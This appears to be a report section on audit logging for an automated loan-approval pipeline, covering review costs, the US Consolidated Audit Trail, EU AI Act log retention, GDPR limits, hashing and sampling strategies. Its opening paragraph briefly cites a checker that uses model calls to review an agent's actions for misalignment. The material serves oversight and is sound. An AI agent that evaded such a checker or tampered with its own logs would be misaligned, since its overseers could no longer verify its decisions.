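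Automated review is cheap. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a checker that uses several model calls to review an agent's actions. The checker cost an average of $0.011 per case across four commercial models, or $110 for 10,000 decisions. Reviewing a case took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a model the researchers ran themselves. The checker looks for misaligned actions but does not recompute figures.

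Paying people to check records costs much more. If an auditor needs ten minutes per loan, checking 10,000 loans takes 1,667 hours, which is a day's work for more than 200 people. Checking a random sample of 299 takes about 50 hours.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows how costs can grow in a very large system. It tracks orders across the country's stock and options markets as they are created, changed, and executed or cancelled. The SEC adopted it after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed and partly recovered in less than an hour. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw recalls in *Declawing The CAT* that the agency needed nearly five months to determine the causes.

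The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the original plan with what happened.

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget |

The volume was more than ten times the forecast, and the cost was more than four times the forecast. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives only about $1.60 per million records, so the system is expensive because it records so much.

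The budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million. In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete all data older than three years and to stop producing some interim links between the stages of an order unless a regulator requests them. It expected these and earlier changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

Exchanges and brokers have been arguing over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A plan the SEC approved in 2023 let exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, partly for that reason (National Law Review, *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, 2025). The trading firm Citadel Securities then demanded the return of $119 million in fees (Corso, *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund*, 2026).

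In March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year interim model for funding the CAT. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the model splits each trade's CAT costs equally among the exchange or regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. In November, the SEC (2026) proposed to take control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report their data and, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, keep records of it for at least three years.

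The SEC has also gradually removed personal data from the system. In 2020, it let the operators leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it extended this to the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains that, after a breach, criminals could use these details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026, the SEC made the exemptions part of the CAT's rules and allowed the operators to delete names and addresses they had already collected.

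Crenshaw opposed the 2025 decision, which she compared to "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime". She argued that it could make fraud harder to spot and victims harder to compensate. The CAT still gives each customer a consistent anonymous identifier, so a regulator can add up one trader's orders without knowing who the trader is. To identify the trader, the regulator has to use other sources, such as an older system for requesting records from brokers. Keeping names separate from the other records would suit a lender too, because an auditor can recompute a debt ratio without the applicant's name.

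### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its logging duties would cover the lender's pipeline. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically log three kinds of events: those that indicate a risk or a substantial modification, those needed to monitor the system after release, and those needed to monitor its operation.

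Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. A lender that builds its own pipeline is both provider and deployer. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and financial law may require a longer one.

An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the high-risk duties, including these. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

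- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, which include credit. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

### Whether the minimum log is enough for the loan

Suppose the lender logs that version 3.1 of the system started at 10:42, read the applicant's file, calculated a ratio of 36.25%, raised no alert and approved the loan. That log could plausibly satisfy Article 12, which does not explicitly require lineage.

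| What the auditor needs | In this log |
|---|---|
| Reported ratio and system version | Yes |
| The €1,450 and €4,000 behind the ratio | No |
| All twelve months of pay records | No |
| All four debts on the day of the decision | No |
| The search's limit of three results | No |

The auditor could not repeat even the division from this log alone. If the lender had kept the pay records and a restorable debt register elsewhere, the auditor could still recompute the ratio as 45.7%. But without a record of the search and its limit, explaining the gap or finding other loans with the same fault would be much harder.

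Six months is also short for a loan. If the borrower falls behind on payments after fourteen months and asks how the lender approved the loan, the lender may already have deleted the log. A lender that wants to answer such questions should keep the records for at least as long as borrowers can bring a claim.

### The conflict with data protection law

The GDPR limits what the lender may keep, and three of its rules matter most here:

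- **Data minimisation:** The lender may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A payslip may also reveal a trade union subscription, for example, which has no bearing on gross income.
- **Storage limitation:** The lender may not keep data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a number of years, so the lender has to choose a period and justify it.
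- **Erasure:** People can ask the lender to delete their data in certain circumstances. The lender can generally refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

The AI Act's six-month minimum gives the lender a reason to keep the required logs for that long, but it does not automatically justify keeping every payslip and prompt for ten years. Auditing can be a legitimate purpose for keeping records, but the lender has to decide which fields an audit needs.

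Deletion is also technically difficult. If a hash chain contains the payslip itself, deleting the payslip breaks the chain. The lender can avoid this by storing the payslip elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain.

But a hash may still reveal personal data. If a monthly debt payment is a whole number of euros up to 5,000, anyone with its hash can calculate all 5,000 possible hashes and find the one that matches. The usual protection is a salt, a long random value that the software adds to the data before hashing. Once the lender deletes the salt together with the record, guessing no longer works.

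Yu and colleagues warn that when repeated text is stored only once, identical hashes can reveal that two customers have the same content. Shared text also has to stay until no record needs it, so deleting one customer's reference doesn't necessarily delete the text. They recommend keeping a separate store for each customer, salting hashes where matches are sensitive, and counting the references to each piece of text. Separate stores save less space because the same text may appear in several of them.

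### Four ways to store the evidence

A lender can log the full records, only their hashes, or copies with identifying details removed. It can also leave the records in their original systems and log a reference to the exact version. These methods differ most once the lender deletes the originals.

| What the log holds | Recomputation after the originals are gone | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | Possible from the log's copy | Creates a second store of personal data |
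| Hashes only | Impossible, unless someone else has a copy | Cannot supply a missing amount |
| Redacted records | Possible if the amounts and dates remain | Makes it hard to compare the amounts with outside records |
| References to exact versions | Impossible | Depends on the original system keeping old versions |

Hashes are still useful if the borrower has kept the digital payslips. The auditor can hash the borrower's files and confirm that they are the ones the lender received. A new scan of the same payslip would have a different hash.

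For the loan, a redacted record could contain twelve pay amounts, four debt payments, their dates and a random case number. An auditor could recalculate the 45.7% figure from it, but could not find out whether a debt belonged to someone else. The record may still be personal data, because a combination of exact amounts can identify a person.

If the lender has to erase every copy, none of the four methods allows recomputation afterward. The lender can instead have an auditor recompute a random sample of ratios shortly before the deletion date and keep only overall results, such as the number of mismatches. Later auditors would have to trust that check.

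### Spending less on logs

The lender could keep full records only for higher-stakes decisions, such as loans above €20,000. Small borrowers would then find it harder to challenge a decision, and a fault that affected only small loans could go unnoticed.

The loan amount is a safer basis for the choice than a figure the pipeline calculates, because the lender knows the amount before the pipeline runs. If the lender kept full records only for ratios above 38%, the loan would get a short record, because the pipeline reported its ratio as 36.25% when the correct ratio was 45.7%. That error also led to the loan's approval, and the short record would leave out the evidence of it.

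Random selection avoids this problem. If the lender kept full records for a random 5% of decisions, it would store 0.1 GB a day instead of 2 GB. Those 500 decisions a day would be more than enough for the random sample of 299 loans. Software outside the pipeline should make the selection, and the pipeline should have no access to it. But 95% of borrowers who complain would have no full record. A lender could combine the two methods by keeping full records for all large loans and a random share of small ones.

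The lender can also remove detail from records as they age. It might keep everything for the first year, then only amounts, dates and version numbers. After that, an auditor could still recompute the ratio but not read the prompt or the original search result. Some logging also offsets part of the work it adds, as in the MATRIX tests, where dependency records reduced the work repeated after a policy change.

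### Logs that thieves want and nobody reads

A detailed log can attract thieves more than the systems it describes, because it gathers data from those systems in one place. AgentLoupe, for instance, captures messages to the model before the software encrypts them. In a loan pipeline, its database would contain readable payslips and debt records, and possibly passwords that an agent had used. The lender should encrypt this database, restrict access to it and record who opens it. Deleting data on schedule also limits how much a thief can take.

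A log can create these risks without providing any benefit. The Post Office paid for an audit store that could have resolved disputes over shortfalls, but seldom consulted it. But counting how often staff open a log is a poor test of its value, because a record may matter only in one rare dispute. Auditors can test its value better by recomputing a few past loans every three months and noting which records they used. If they never need the full conversation history but repeatedly lack the old debt register, the lender should spend less on keeping conversations and more on keeping the register.
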